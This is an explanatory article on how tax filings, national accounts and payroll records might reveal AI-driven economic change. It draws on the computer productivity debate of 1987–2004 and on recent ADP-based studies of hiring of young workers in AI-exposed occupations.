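# Tax records and national accounts as early evidence of AI-driven economic change

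## What tax filings and national accounts record, and when

National accounts are the standard system of economic totals, including gross domestic product (GDP), that a country's statistics agency compiles to measure output and income. The agency uses both its own surveys and administrative data, which are records that a government collects to run a tax or benefit system and reuses as statistics. These include payroll filings, in which employers report wages, value added tax (VAT) returns, in which firms report sales and purchases, and company tax returns. The American accounts date from the Great Depression, when the Commerce Department had only fragmentary figures on the economy and commissioned the economist Simon Kuznets to estimate national income. Monthly income figures followed in 1938. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, reports in its handbook, *Concepts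 and Methods of the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts* (2021), that these figures showed an 11 per cent fall in incomes between August 1937 and March 1938 that annual statistics could not track.

Economists now ask whether such records could show, early and reliably, that artificial intelligence is transforming an economy. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution, and economists have proposed various numerical thresholds for that scale. In *Making AI Count*, Coyle and Poquiz (2025) expect official statistics to show such a change only after long lags, because agencies must first update their classifications and even their concepts. They use the steam engine as an analogy. If anyone had compiled tables of trade between industries at the time, the tables would have shown rising quantities of engines and cotton, but not the factory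 system that connected the two.

### Three ways of counting GDP

A firm's value added is its sales minus its intermediate inputs, which are the goods and services it buys and uses up in production, such as an AI subscription. Statisticians subtract these inputs to avoid counting the same work twice. The output measure of GDP adds up value added across all producers, then adds taxes on products, such as VAT, and subtracts subsidies. The spending measure adds up what households, governments, investors and foreign customers pay for finished goods and services, and subtracts imports. The income measure adds up employees' pay, company profits, the earnings of the self-employed, and taxes less subsidies on production and products. In principle the three totals agree, because whatever a buyer spends on a finished product becomes somebody's pay, profit or tax, or goes abroad.

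Tax records are used mostly in the income measure of GDP. *Developments and Challenges in Production of Supply and Use Tables* (Gittins, 2023), written from inside the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the national statistics agency, describes the British sources. Employers' filings under Pay As You Earn, the payroll tax system, supply the figure for wages, and corporation tax returns supply most of the figure for company profits. Both are filed with HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority. The output measure relies mainly on business surveys and less on VAT returns, which since December 2017 have supplied growth rates for small and medium-sized firms in selected industries (ONS, 2022). The spending measure uses surveys of households and businesses, government accounts and, for trade in goods, HMRC's customs data. Services bought from abroad don't pass through customs, so the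 ONS estimates trade in services largely from surveys. The main one covers 14,000 businesses a year, and a British firm's subscription to an American AI model is counted as an import only if that survey picks it up.

The United States has no VAT, and Census Bureau surveys supply most of its spending data. For income data, BEA's *Principal Source Data* (2019) lists the wage records that employers file for state unemployment insurance. It also lists Internal Revenue Service (IRS) tabulations of tax returns as a source for corporate profits and business owners' incomes.

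The first totals disagree because each measure has its own sources. The ONS reconciles them in supply and use tables, which show who supplies and uses each product, across 112 industries and 112 products. From these it derives input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from every other. Balancing the tables in 2019 took more than 80 rounds by hand. Gittins reports that the staff barely adjust wages from payroll filings and adjust less reliable figures instead.

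### A firm that buys an AI service

A hypothetical firm has sales of 100 to households. It buys inputs worth 40 from other domestic firms, pays wages of 45 and makes a profit of 15, so its value added is 60. It then buys an AI service for 10 and dismisses workers who earned 20, while its sales stay at 100.

| Record | Entry | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll filing | Wages | 45 | 25 |
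| VAT return | Sales | 100 | 100 |
| VAT return | Purchases | 40 | 50 |
| Corporate tax return | Profit | 15 | 25 |
| Input-output table | Purchases of computer services | 0 | 10 |
| Input-output table | Value added | 60 | 50 |

The VAT return shows the firm's total purchases but not what it bought, so the extra 10 could equally be rent or legal fees. With VAT at 20 per cent and a domestic supplier, the firm's VAT payment falls from 12 to 10 and the supplier pays the other 2. The firm's labour share, the part of value added paid to workers, falls from 75 per cent to 50.

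What happens to GDP depends on who sold the service. If the supplier is domestic and buys nothing in, its value added is 10, which added to the firm's 50 gives 60, the same as before. If the supplier is foreign, that 10 is an import and GDP falls by 10. The spending measure gives the same answer, because households still spend 100 and the country now subtracts 10 of imports. In both cases the dismissed workers stay idle. Suppose they find jobs elsewhere in which they add value equal to their old wages of 20, and somebody buys what they make:

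| Value added by the firm, a domestic AI supplier and the dismissed workers | Workers idle | Workers re-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic supplier | 60 | 80 |
| Foreign supplier | 50 | 70 |

In general, GDP changes by R − M, where R is the value that the dismissed workers add in their new jobs and M is the part of the AI bill that goes abroad. M can be large even with a domestic supplier, if that supplier rents its computers from a foreign company. If the workers find only poorly paid work that adds value of 8, and the supplier is foreign, GDP falls by 2. So a technology that raises the firm's profit by two thirds can raise GDP, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending mostly on what happens to the workers afterwards. Total wages across all payroll filings fall by 20 while the workers are out of work and return to their old level once the workers earn their old pay again. After that, only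 records that follow people from one employer to the next still show that anything happened.

These figures also depend on whether the AI purchase counts as an investment. National accountants treat a product that a firm uses for several years as an investment, which is final spending, and the 2025 revision of the international accounting rules lists AI as a distinct type of software asset. If the firm had bought a lasting licence for the same 10, its intermediate inputs would have stayed at 40 and its value added at 60. If the supplier was domestic and the workers stayed idle, GDP would then have risen by 10, whereas the subscription left it unchanged.

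These figures are all in money. To measure the volume of output, statisticians divide spending by a price index called a deflator. If sales rise from 100 to 110 while prices rise by 10 per cent, the volume is unchanged. AI makes this harder because a service can improve greatly while its subscription price stays the same. A quality-adjusted price index counts the improvement as a price cut. Suppose the firm's AI service becomes twice as good and still costs 10, but what households receive does not change. In quality-adjusted terms, the supplier now produces 20 and the firm uses up 20, so the volume of the firm's value added falls to 40 and the total stays at 60. To get this result, the agency must deflate the firm's sales and purchases with separate indices, a method called double deflation, which the ONS adopted in 2021. It previously applied one index to both. In this example, that would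 leave the firm's value added at 50 and the total at 70, showing growth even though households had gained nothing.

### Lag, coverage, bias and attribution

A record's usefulness for detecting AI-driven change depends on how late it arrives, whom it covers, which way it is biased, and whether anyone can attribute a change in it to AI.

Lag is the time from an economic event to the first published figure that includes it. Britain's first quarterly GDP estimate appears about six weeks after the quarter ends, while the most detailed American input-output tables take about five years. Agencies also revise early figures as fuller data arrive. The ONS describes this as an unavoidable trade-off between speed and accuracy, and estimates that waiting for all the relevant information could delay publication by up to three years.

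A fast record usually holds little detail because detail takes time to collect. The monthly surveys behind early US figures go to small samples of firms, ask few questions and are mostly voluntary. The economic census asks far more, and firms must answer it, but it takes place only every five years. A company can file its tax return only after it has closed its books for the year. Employers make payroll filings continually, and these are quick partly because they contain so little. According to ONS, they record the amount, the date of payment, and the start and end dates of the job, but not the period of work that the payment covers.

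Agencies fill the gaps in early estimates with forecasts and models. At the first quarterly estimate, the ONS holds about 80 per cent of the data for the output measure of GDP, 60 per cent for spending and 40 per cent for income. In the United States in 2014, according to BEA, 28 per cent of the source data for the first GDP estimate was "trend-based", mostly extrapolated from earlier estimates. If AI changed the trend in a service industry estimated this way, the figures for that industry would continue the old trend until actual data replaced them. The income side, where a shift from wages to profit would appear, has the least early data. Comprehensive data made up less than 1 per cent of the sources for the first two American estimates of total income, and reached 34 per cent only when payroll tabulations arrived a quarter later.

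Coverage depends on who files. American unemployment insurance covers about 97 per cent of wage and salary workers, but Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, points out that it leaves out independent contractors, a growing share of the workforce. Beech warns that records built on it probably undercount the workers most vulnerable to AI. A firm that replaced a freelance translator with a chatbot would make no change to its wage records. Britain's business register, from which the ONS draws its survey samples, misses some small firms that have no employees and sales below the VAT threshold. Free use of AI leaves no transaction to record. Coyle and Poquiz cite May 2025 figures of 15.5 million subscribers to OpenAI's standard paid service among some 400 million weekly users.

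Bias comes partly from methods, such as a deflator that misses improvements in quality, and partly from taxpayers, who gain by reporting less income and more costs. The tax gap, the difference between the tax people and firms owe and the tax they pay, is a rough gauge of the bias from taxpayers. HMRC's *Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026) puts the gap at 18.1 per cent for corporation tax, 6.6 per cent for VAT and 4.0 per cent for income tax, National Insurance and capital gains tax together. Not all of this is due to dishonesty, since HMRC attributes 35 per cent of the total gap to carelessness, 16 per cent to error and 12 per cent to evasion.

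Tax records capture wages well because employers report them, and employers have a reason to report them in full, since wages reduce their taxable profit. People who report their own income do so less fully. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2024) put the tax gap for 2022-23 at 12.6 per cent for everyone who files a personal return, and at 24.3 per cent for the self-employed and small partnerships. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Tax Gap* describes the same pattern in the United States, where taxpayers are far more likely to underreport income that no employer or bank has reported to the IRS. The ONS adds an estimate of concealed income to its income measure of GDP, but its spending measure needs no such correction for tax evasion because buyers have little reason to misstate what they spent.

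Understatement does little harm to someone looking for change unless its size varies. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2022), a summary updated each year, now shows the corporation tax gap rising from 15.6 per cent in 2019-20 to 18.1 per cent in 2024-25. If the whole gap were hidden profit, which is an overestimate, companies whose true profits had not changed would have reported about 3 per cent less. That is small beside the jump from 15 to 25 in the example, but large enough to obscure a gradual rise in profits across a whole economy. HMRC also revises its estimates. It put the total tax gap for 2022-23 at 4.8 per cent in 2024, 5.7 per cent in 2025 and 6.6 per cent in 2026.

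Attribution is the hardest of the four. If the foreign AI supplier in the example were a foreign call centre that also charged 10, the payroll filing, VAT return and corporate tax return would be the same. The input-output table would differ only if it separated the two services. Coyle and Poquiz note that existing surveys tend to group AI services with other software, and that statistics agencies do not collect data on which AI services firms buy. Beech concludes that federal data cannot yet show conclusively whether AI is driving changes in the US labour market.

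Researchers therefore usually approach the question indirectly, by comparing workers or industries according to their AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or assist. To estimate exposure, they commonly start from a list of the tasks in each occupation, such as O*NET, the US Labor Department's database. People or a language model then judge whether AI could do each task or speed it up substantially, and the researchers average the judgements, often giving more weight to core tasks. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, four of which AI could speed up substantially, would score 0.4. Other scores start from logs of what people use AI models for.

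If pay or hiring then falls in high-scoring occupations and holds up in low-scoring ones, AI becomes a more plausible cause, though anything else that affected the same occupations at the same time would produce the same pattern. The method also needs records that identify occupations, and tax records often do not. The Census Bureau's linked wage records, which follow American workers from employer to employer, include the industry but not the occupation. A researcher using them has to give everyone who works in a hospital, from nurses to programmers, the average score for hospitals.

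## Computers in the US statistics, 1987 to 2004

Economists had similar trouble tracing the effect of computers. American firms bought more and more of them during the 1970s and 1980s, yet official productivity growth stayed low. In July 1987 the MIT economist Robert Solow, who won the Nobel prize later that year, wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this mismatch the Solow paradox.

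US productivity growth was still slow in the mid-1990s. David (2000) reports in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by 0.83 per cent a year between 1988 and 1996, compared with about 3.1 per cent between 1950 and 1972. Total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth not explained by growth in labour, capital and other inputs, was 0.11 per cent a year.

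Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, compared computers with electric motors in 1990. Generating stations were running in New York and London by 1881, but an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*. Steam-powered factories drove all their machines from one engine through shafts and belts. At first, owners who electrified mostly replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts. The big savings came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the others. Most did this only in the 1910s and 1920s, because it meant building new factories.

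By 2000 David found economists divided among three explanations of the paradox. Some thought the statistics missed real gains. Others thought enthusiasts had oversold computers and exaggerated how much firms were spending on them. David thought firms need decades to reorganise around such a technology. These explanations are compatible, and later evidence partly supports each.

### Pricing a better computer

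Until December 1985, BEA kept its price index for computers at 100 every year (Landefeld and Grimm 2000, *A Note on the Impact of Hedonics and Computers on Real GDP*). If a new computer cost the same as the old one and ran ten times as fast, BEA recorded the same volume of investment. It then worked with IBM to introduce quality-adjusted prices based on a hedonic index, which estimates statistically how much buyers pay for each characteristic of a product. Landefeld and Grimm compare this with pricing strawberries by weight instead of by the box.

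Suppose a firm buys a computer for $2,000. A year later, the model on sale is twice as fast and costs $2,200. A statistician collects the prices and specifications of many models on sale that year and runs a regression to estimate how price varies with speed, memory and other features. If the estimate is that doubling the speed adds $1,000, last year's machine would now sell for $1,200, 40 per cent less than before.

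| Method | Price index in year 2 | Volume bought in year 2, at year 1 prices | Change in volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index fixed at 100, as before December 1985 | 100 | $220,000 | +10% |
| Price per machine | 110 | $200,000 | 0 |
| Hedonic index | 60 | $366,667 | +83% |

BEA's computer price index, which the St. Louis Fed publishes in its FRED database as *Final sales of computers (chain-type price index)*, fell from 41,957 in 1978 to 8,578 in 1988, with 2017 set at 100. A firm that spent the same sum in both years therefore bought almost five times as much computing in 1988.

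The new index did not resolve Solow's paradox. BEA had already adopted it when he wrote, and if anything it deepened the puzzle, because firms now appeared to be investing in far more computing with no visible return. In the late 1990s, some people also suspected that the method had produced the boom in American growth. Landefeld and Grimm, who worked at BEA, calculated that computers and software contributed 0.24 percentage points of annual GDP growth in 1973–95 and 0.68 points in 1995–99, an increase of 0.44 points out of a total rise in growth of 1.37. They also compared the hedonic index with a traditional one that follows identical models over time. For desktop computers between 1994 and 1998, the traditional index fell by 30.6 per cent a year and the hedonic one by 31.0.

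Their comparison is good evidence that the computer prices were about right. The larger bias was probably in the industries that used computers. For about 20 per cent of GDP, including education and some financial services, BEA still estimated the volume of output from costs or from inputs such as hours worked. If a bank's measured output rises only when its staff work more hours, its measured labour productivity can't grow, even if computers help staff do more in each hour. When BEA replaced this method for banking with an index of services, measured annual GDP growth rose by 0.05 percentage points. The same problem could be much larger for AI, since *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that the quality-adjusted price of AI falls by about 94 per cent a year.

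### Counting software as investment

In October 1999 BEA began to count business and government spending on software as investment. Until then it had counted only software that manufacturers bundled with equipment or embedded in it, according to Moylan's *Estimation of Software in the U.S. National Accounts*. It had treated other purchased software as an intermediate input, like the AI subscription in the earlier example. The change added packaged software, custom software written by outside contractors, and software written by a firm's own programmers. In-house software has no sale price, so BEA estimates its value from costs such as the programmers' pay.

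The St. Louis Fed (1999) put software investment at $123.4 billion in 1998, or 1.4 per cent of GDP, and estimated that counting software as investment added about 0.1 percentage points a year to measured growth between 1991 and mid-1999. This small correction came twelve years after Solow's remark. BEA also applied it back to 1959, so today's figures for the 1980s include investment that was missing from the official data at the time.

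Software prices remained poorly measured. For custom and in-house software, BEA at first used an index of programmers' pay and other costs, which assumes that programmers never become more productive. It relaxed this assumption in 2003. Strassner and Wasshausen (2021), in *BEA Deflators for Information and Communications Technology Goods and Services*, describe later experiments with a database of more than 8,000 software projects. In these experiments, quality-adjusted prices fell by 10 to 25 per cent a year between 2006 and 2013, while the official index rose by about 1 per cent a year. The true rate is uncertain, because results varied widely with the method and a larger program is not necessarily a better one.

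### Making computers and using them

*The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000) estimates that labour productivity growth rose from about 1.6 per cent a year in the first half of the 1990s to nearly 2.7 per cent in the second. To find out how much of this came from computers, Oliner and Sichel used growth accounting, a method that Solow pioneered in 1957. It splits the growth of output per hour into the contribution of extra capital per hour (capital deepening), the contribution of a better-qualified workforce, and total factor productivity growth, which is whatever remains.

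The contribution of each type of capital to output growth is its share of total income multiplied by its own growth rate. The income a computer earns is not observed, so Oliner and Sichel estimate it from what the computer must earn to be worth buying. In 1997 a firm needed a gross return of 68 per cent a year on a personal computer: 4 points for a normal return on capital, about 30 for depreciation, and 34 for the expected fall in computer prices. In the early 1990s hardware earned about 1.4 per cent of business income and its stock grew by 17 per cent a year, so it contributed 0.014 × 17, or about a quarter of a percentage point, to annual output growth. This supports the view, also reviewed in Triplett's *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (1998), that computers were too small a part of the economy to matter much. In 1996–99 the contribution of hardware rose to about 0.6 points, and that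 of hardware, software and communication equipment together to 1.1.

Computers also raise productivity in the industry that makes them. Oliner and Sichel estimated this gain from prices. If chip prices fall steeply while chipmakers' input costs hold steady, the makers must be getting more output from each unit of input to stay in business. Intel's average profit margin rose from 20 per cent in 1990–95 to 25 per cent in 1996–99, which suggests that weak demand did not cause the fall in prices.

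Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000), in *Raising the Speed Limit*, used a similar method with a broader definition of output. The two teams' estimates of what lay behind the speed-up, in percentage points a year, are close:

| Source of the speed-up in output per hour | Oliner and Sichel, 1991–95 to 1996–99 | Jorgenson and Stiroh, 1990–95 to 1995–98 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | about 1 | about 1 |
| More capital per hour | almost 0.5 from information technology, under 0.05 from other capital | 0.49 from all capital |
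| Total factor productivity | 0.26 from making computers and their chips, plus gains elsewhere | 0.63 |
| Quality of the workforce | slightly negative | −0.12 |

Oliner and Sichel credited information technology with about two thirds of the speed-up, and concluded that it "largely is the story". Jorgenson and Stiroh traced much of the gain in total factor productivity to the makers of computers and chips, whose prices fell by 28 per cent a year in 1995–98, against 15 per cent in 1990–95. They found little sign that the benefits spilled over to users. Productivity grew slowly in finance and other services that had bought many computers, though Jorgenson and Stiroh acknowledged that poor measurement of service output might be partly responsible.

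Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, read the same data more sceptically. He first argued that part of the acceleration was an ordinary cyclical upswing and that improvements in making computers explained the rest, so using computers had contributed nothing to it. After the accounts were revised in October 1999, he raised his estimate of the underlying acceleration from 0.3 to 0.5 points, which was more than computer manufacturing could explain. The dispute is hard to settle because growth accounting relies on an assumption about how much firms gain from using computers. It calculates what computers contributed from what firms paid for them, assuming that firms invest until every kind of capital earns the same net return. If firms wasted money on computers, the calculation would still include a normal return on them.

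Growth accounting can at least trace computers, because firms buy them as capital. But according to BEA's *Early Estimates of AI's Economic Impact*, adopting AI does not always require a large capital investment, so growth accounting may miss much of AI use.

Acceptance came several years after the event. In July 1996 Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, told Congress that new technology had fundamentally changed the structure of the American economy. Most academic economists were still waiting in January 2000, when David wrote that it was too early to tell a lasting change from a temporary one, since a few good years look much the same as a cyclical upswing. Later that year Jorgenson and Stiroh saw a consensus emerging that something fundamental had changed. By 2004 economists broadly agreed that information technology explained much of the acceleration up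 to 2000, according to Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, in *Will the U.S. Productivity Resurgence Continue?*

### Incomes and tax receipts

The income measure of GDP showed the change sooner. BEA publishes it as gross domestic income (GDI), alongside the spending measure, which Americans usually call GDP. GDI grew consistently faster in the late 1990s, by about half a percentage point a year after 1995 on Oliner and Sichel's estimate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) uses GDP to calculate the US productivity figures it publishes. Its comparison of the two measures quotes Steven Braun of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, who credited GDI with the first real-time evidence that productivity growth had picked up after 1995. The Council discussed the gap between the two measures as early as its 1997 annual report.

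Nalewaik (2010), in *The Income- and Expenditure-Side Estimates of U.S. Output Growth*, used revisions to test whether GDI deserved this credit. BEA later revised GDP up towards the first estimates of GDI. If GDI had been wrong, BEA should have revised it down towards GDP. In quarterly data for 1994 to 2006, when the first estimate of GDI growth was one percentage point above that of GDP growth, BEA later raised GDP growth by 0.28 to 0.42 percentage points on average. GDI showed no tendency to move towards GDP.

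One objection is that the pattern is an accident of the 1999 software decision, which raised GDP for unrelated reasons. But when Nalewaik removed the effects of major changes in method from the annual revisions, the relationship became closer. He was cautious about the short sample, and when he extended it back to 1966 the tendency was only marginally significant. Still, a second episode supports him. After the 2001 recession, GDI showed a slower recovery than GDP, and BEA later revised GDP down. Much of the early information came from the wage records that employers file for unemployment insurance.

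GDI has since become less reliable. BEA reviews how far its estimates of quarterly growth published about three months after the quarter differ from the latest figures. In a BLS comparison of these reviews, the average difference for GDI rose from 1.33 percentage points in the 2011 review to 1.91 in the 2024 review. For GDP it was 1.26 in the 2024 review. Both are large beside average growth of just over 2 per cent a year, so a half-point gap between the two measures is weaker evidence now than it was in 1997.

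Tax receipts appeared to give an even stronger signal. In January 1997 the Congressional Budget Office expected a federal deficit of about $120 billion in fiscal year 1998. The year ended with a surplus of $69 billion, mostly because tax receipts were far above the forecast. Federal individual income tax receipts rose 70 per cent, from $590 billion in fiscal 1995 to just over $1,000 billion in 2000, while GDP in current dollars grew by about a third. They then fell to $858 billion in 2002 and $794 billion in 2003.

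Share prices explain much of the rise and fall in income tax receipts. Treasury figures show that the capital gains Americans reported for tax rose from $180 billion in 1995 to $644 billion in 2000, then fell to $269 billion in 2002. Tax on those gains rose from about $44 billion to $127 billion, then fell to $49 billion. These changes account for roughly a fifth of the increase in income tax receipts and more than a third of the drop. Employees' profits on stock options added to the swing, because the tax system usually treats them as wages. The recession and the tax cuts of 2001 also reduced receipts. Labour productivity, however, kept growing quickly, and Jorgenson and colleagues described an acceleration that continued despite the economic shocks of those years. Someone relying on tax receipts would have concluded in 2002 that the computer boom was over, but rapid productivity growth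 continued for about two more years.

GDI was probably a real early signal of faster growth, perhaps with some share-price effect in the quarterly data, whereas much of the swing in tax receipts was a share-price effect. It is reasonable to suspect that share prices inflated GDI too. The Center for Economic and Policy Research, a Washington think tank, notes in a comment on GDP and GDI that income usually falls slightly short of output. It lists as exceptions the late 1990s, when share prices boomed, and the peak of the following business cycle, when house prices did. In principle GDI excludes capital gains, since selling a share at a profit produces nothing. In a 2010 presentation Nalewaik considered two ways they might get in. Taxpayers might misreport gains as ordinary income, but they have little reason to, because capital gains are taxed at a lower rate. Stock options might enter the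 quarterly figures as pay without a matching deduction from profits, but the annual figures should correct this. The revisions are stronger evidence than either point, because they moved GDP towards GDI even though the spending surveys behind GDP do not record employees' gains on shares.

Neither record could show that computers were the cause. GDI measures total income but not the technology behind it, so economists still needed the price indices and growth accounting to make the link to computers.

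### The productivity J-curve

David's explanation, that firms must reorganise before a technology pays off, also implies an error in the statistics. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson saw the Solow paradox returning with AI, and argued that optimism about a technology and disappointing statistics can both be justified. They worked out the accounting in a later paper, *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology, one with uses across the whole economy, also has to redesign its processes, retrain its staff and build up data. This work is an investment because it pays off over several years, but national accounts record very little of it.

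A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, each producing output worth 1 a year. It buys a new technology and assigns 20 workers to reorganisation for a year. They then return to production, and the firm's output rises to 110.

| Stage | Workers producing | Workers reorganising | Measured output | Output if reorganisation counts as investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Reorganisation | 80 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
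| Afterwards | 100 | 0 | 110 | 110 |

In the year of reorganisation, measured productivity falls by 20 per cent, from 100 to 80, although everyone is working as productively as before. The next year it rises by 37.5 per cent, to 110. Part of that gain is a return on the 20 the firm spent on reorganising, just as part of a factory's output is a return on its machines. If that return is 5, total factor productivity is only about 5 per cent higher than at the start, while the official figures show 10 per cent. A graph of measured productivity over time is shaped like a J, dipping and then rising above its starting point.

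Firms reorganise at different times, so the error for the whole economy depends on the balance between unrecorded investment, which is missing output, and unrecorded capital in use, which is a missing input. Official figures understate productivity growth while unrecorded investment is growing fast, and overstate it later, when the capital is in use. Comparing GDP with GDI doesn't reveal the error, because both are too low by the same amount. In the example, the 20 workers' wages count as income, but the firm's profit is lower by the same 20, so total income also falls to 80.

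Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used the stock market to estimate the size of the effect. If investors value a firm with a dollar of computer capital at well over a dollar more than a similar firm without it, the excess suggests that the firm also owns assets the accounts do not record. They calculate that counting the hidden assets linked to computer hardware and software would put the level of total factor productivity 15.9 per cent above the official figure by the end of 2017. The estimate depends on investors valuing firms correctly, which the share prices of 1999 and 2000 give some reason to doubt.

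Michael Kiley of the Federal Reserve Board had made a related argument in 1999. He assumed that new computers disrupt a firm's normal work in proportion to how many it buys, and estimated that their contribution to growth had been negative since the mid-1970s. Oliner and Sichel thought this overstated the cost of the transition, because firms keep paying for software, training and support after installing the machines. The same objection applies to the J-curve. If reorganisation never ends, much of it is a running cost and should not count as investment.

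### The slowdown after 2004

In 2004 Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh projected that private-sector productivity would grow by 2.6 per cent a year over the next decade. Officially measured labour productivity instead grew by about 1.3 per cent a year between 2005 and 2015, down from 2.8 per cent between 1995 and 2004. Smartphones, search engines and social networks spread during those years, so some economists and technology executives suspected that the gains were again missing from the statistics.

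In a 2016 paper for the Brookings Institution, David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf tested whether measurement errors explain the slowdown in US labour productivity growth after 2004. They agreed that official prices for computers and communication equipment missed a good deal of improvement, and that for some products the error had grown. But the United States made much more of this equipment in 1995–2004 than it did afterwards, so correcting the prices adds more to productivity growth in those years than in later ones and makes the slowdown larger. They argued that free services such as search and social media mostly make people's leisure time more valuable. This is a real benefit, but GDP is not designed to measure it, and their estimates of its size were too small to make up for the lost growth.

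Chad Syverson, who co-wrote the J-curve paper, reached a similar conclusion in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2017. He calculated that if productivity had kept growing at its earlier pace, annual US output would have been about $3 trillion higher by 2015. Existing estimates of the value of internet services to consumers fell far short of that. Productivity growth had slowed in dozens of countries, and the size of the slowdown was unrelated to how much digital technology a country made or used. Mismeasurement could explain even a modest share of the missing output only if the true growth of the digital industries was several times the recorded figure.

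Syverson also examined why gross domestic income had on average exceeded GDP since 2004. He found that the excess had begun before the productivity slowdown and came from unusually high profits, with no unusual rise in pay. This weakened the view that the excess showed companies were paying workers to make products that they then gave away. That view was already doubtful, because a company's loss on a free product cancels the wages in total income.

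These replies concern prices and free products, so they do not rule out the J-curve. Unrecorded reorganisation could have produced the slowdown in two ways. Firms may have begun a new round of it after 2004, in which case true productivity growth was higher than measured. Or the figures for 1995–2004 may have included the returns on earlier reorganisation, in which case they overstated the boom and there was less of a slowdown to explain.

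## US payroll records and the hiring of young workers since 2022

Economists looking for early effects of AI have turned to employment records, which are available sooner than productivity figures and track individual people. Most measure changes from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Four sets of US records are relevant: a private payroll company's files, employers' wage reports for unemployment insurance, and two collections of unemployment benefit claims. None shows heavy job losses across the economy. Economists disagree about people in their early twenties, whom firms seem to be hiring less often for office and computing jobs, and about when this decline began.

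### A payroll company's files

ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, serves firms that employ more than 26 million people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's payroll records to track monthly employment from January 2021 to June 2026. Its sample is limited to full-time workers under 70 at firms with records for every month, and includes between 3.5 and 5 million people a month.

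ADP's files include job titles, which most tax records lack. ADP's researchers sort more than 7,000 standard titles into official occupations. The Stanford team then ranked the occupations by AI exposure and split them into five groups, each with the same number of occupations. The team's main exposure score, which researchers from OpenAI and academia published in *Science* in 2024, reflects how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help a worker do in half the time or less. Software developers and customer service representatives fall into the most exposed group, and cleaners, plumbers and warehouse labourers into the least exposed. In November 2022, the most exposed group contained 38 per cent of the workers in the sample and the least exposed 6 per cent, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the main results every month.

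About 30 per cent of ADP's records have no job title. The team filled many of these gaps with the title that the same worker had in another month. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed group fell by 12 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026 with the gaps filled, and by 8 per cent when the team instead dropped the workers without titles.

Employers must file wage reports with the state but can choose whether to use ADP, so ADP's files cover a different set of firms from tax records. The Stanford sample has too many large firms, manufacturers and wholesalers, too few shops and restaurants, and hardly any firms with fewer than ten employees. Because it includes only firms with unbroken records, it also leaves out every company founded since January 2021. Total employment in the sample grew by 6.3 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, against 3.1 per cent in the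 official count of payroll jobs. When the team let firms enter and leave the sample, employment fell by 3.7 per cent, partly because clients that switch to another payroll company disappear from the files just as bankrupt ones do.

ADP owns the raw files, and outsiders cannot check them. It financially supports the Stanford lab and may review the paper to prevent the release of confidential information. ADP removes firms' identities before sharing the data, so the team cannot match the records to information about which firms use AI.

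### Six findings

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen report six facts, the first being that AI has not caused job losses visible across the whole economy. Employment in their sample rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI.

Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. The study's headline figure of 19 per cent is the gap between them. If both started at 100, they now stand at 89 and 110, and 89 is 19 per cent below 110. About half of the gap comes from growth in less exposed work, so the figure doesn't mean that a fifth of these young workers lost their jobs. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups rose by about 10 per cent over the same period. People aged 22 to 25 make up less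 than a tenth of the sample, so their losses barely affect the total.

The gap has widened steadily, from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* reported milder figures for July 2026, when employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was 3 per cent lower than a year earlier in highly exposed jobs, the 34th consecutive month of decline, and flat in the least exposed jobs.

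Since 2022, the hiring rate for young workers has fallen more in jobs highly exposed to AI than in other jobs. The team counted a hire when a worker appeared at a firm that had not employed them the month before, and a separation when a worker disappeared from a firm's payroll. Hiring and separation rates have both fallen for workers of all ages. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in others, whereas a wave of dismissals would have raised them.

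The declines also vary with how people use AI. Anthropic publishes an index that sorts conversations with its Claude models into those in which the user hands over a task and those in which the user works on it with the model. Where the share of handed-over tasks was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less. The difference was about 4 points for workers aged 26 to 30 and under 1 point for those over 40. The team considers this its most direct evidence about the mechanism, because explanations such as interest rates or remote work do not predict this pattern. However, Anthropic collected the conversations in 2025 and 2026, after much of the decline had happened, and only from users of its own product.

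Base salaries in ADP's payroll records have grown at similar rates in occupations more and less exposed to AI. These salary figures leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which are largest in well-paid exposed jobs, so they would miss a cut in that part of pay. Wage reports to the state do include bonuses, which is one advantage of tax filings over ADP's salary data.

### From 13 to 19 per cent

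The study's headline figure has risen with each version, but the versions did not measure the same thing.

| Version | Data up to | Comparison | Shortfall for exposed workers aged 22–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | Within the same firm | 13% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | Within the same firm | 16% |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | Across all firms | 19% |
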